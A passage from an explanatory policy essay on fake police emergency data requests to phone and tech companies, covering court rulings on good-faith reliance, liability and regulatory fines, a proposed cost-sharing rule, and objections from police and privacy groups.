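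A state judge later barred prosecutors from using the records, finding no emergency that justified getting them without a warrant. The suspect, Matthew Alexander, sued Verizon for $5 million and lost. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C*, Judge Elrod (2017) held that good faith depends on whether the company acted in an objectively reasonable way, and that Verizon did not have to verify the detective's certified statements. She also reasoned that fear of lawsuits could discourage providers from helping in real emergencies.

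The detective was real, so the court did not have to decide what happens when an impostor signs the form. It considered Verizon's reliance reasonable partly because the detective had given his badge number and title, which an impostor can copy. A victim of a fake request could argue that the emergency exception allows disclosure only to a governmental entity, and an impostor isn't one. The company could reply that the law also protects good-faith reliance on that exception, even when the company is honestly mistaken about who is asking.

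An earlier case suggests the protection might end when a request contains warning signs. According to Justia's summary of *Sams v. Yahoo! Inc* (2013), decided by another federal appeals court, a company that obeys a subpoena is protected if the document looks valid and nothing irregular puts the company on notice. The ProtonMail address and nonexistent detective in Glauner's request to Verizon look like such warnings. A request from a police officer's real but stolen account might contain none. What counts as reasonable could also change as fake requests become better known and checks become cheaper.

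The lawsuit by Glauner's victim might have clarified this, at least for forged warrants, but a federal judge sent it to arbitration in September 2025, according to Law360's *M.D. v. Verizon Communications, Inc. et al*. Arbitrators usually decide in private and don't set precedents for courts. Kodex's *Fraudulent emergency data requests* describes the law on liability for fake requests as unsettled.

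European companies face data-protection regulators as well as lawsuits. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the most serious violations can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Being deceived is not automatically a violation, but the regulator would look at whether the company had taken suitable precautions, and Revolut would have to explain why it did not call during months of requests from one office.

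Fines don't go to victims. In the UK, by contrast, the sending and receiving banks normally each pay half when a victim of bank transfer fraud has to be refunded. Both can help prevent the fraud, because the sending bank can question the payment and the receiving bank can refuse to give a criminal an account.

A similar rule for fake police requests could split the cost between the company that released the data and the police force whose account the impostor used. This would give the company more reason to call back and the force more reason to protect its mailboxes with phishing-resistant logins. If the impostor used a lookalike domain instead, the company would pay alone, since the real force did nothing wrong.

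The harm from a fake request, such as having to move house to escape a stalker, is harder to price than a stolen payment. A company that must pay for every fake request it accepts, but nothing for refusing genuine ones, will also refuse too many, as Elrod feared. Lawmakers could deal with this by limiting liability to companies that skip a reasonable procedure. A company that released only what was needed, contacted the agency and told the subscriber would then keep its protection even if the request turned out to be fake.

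### Objections from police and privacy groups

Police could reasonably object that staged release puts a stranger's judgment ahead of the investigator's. A detective may know that the victim's last messages contain the kidnapper's address, while the reviewer sees only a request for private conversations. Verizon also argued in the Alexander case that questioning officers' assessments of emergencies would conflict with the law's design. The procedure should let the detective explain why a particular record is urgent, but an impostor can also invent an explanation.

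Paperwork is another burden, especially for a police force with only a handful of officers. Notifying the subscriber could also warn a suspect, or tell an abusive partner whose name is on the phone account that the victim has contacted police. Apple and Google already make exceptions to notice for reasons like these. The agency should have to request an exception through a confirmed contact, because otherwise an impostor could keep his victim uninformed by ticking a box.

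An emergency request may still leave enough time to check. Verizon and the Louisiana detective spent over an hour exchanging a form before Verizon released the records, so Verizon had time to call the sheriff's department. Some emergencies leave only minutes, but a company can sort requests by how soon the danger will arrive instead of treating them all as equally urgent.

Privacy groups worry about real officers as well as impostors. Detective Gilley, who signed the form in Louisiana, was a real officer, but a state judge found that he should have obtained a warrant. A call-back would have confirmed his request, so only later court review could have caught the problem. This is a strong reason to require legal documents after the release.

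The EFF wants companies to publish their requirements for police requests and to train all staff who handle those requests to spot fakes. Publishing the requirements would help honest officers get their requests right the first time. Impostors would also learn which forms to include, but that matters little if the decisive check is a call to a number they don't control.

The group also blames companies for collecting so much personal information. A phone company needs a customer's current location to connect calls, so it will always have something a stalker wants. But it could delete location records after a few days, so that neither forged nor exaggerated requests could obtain them. Police would lose some evidence in genuine investigations, including ones that begin weeks after a crime.
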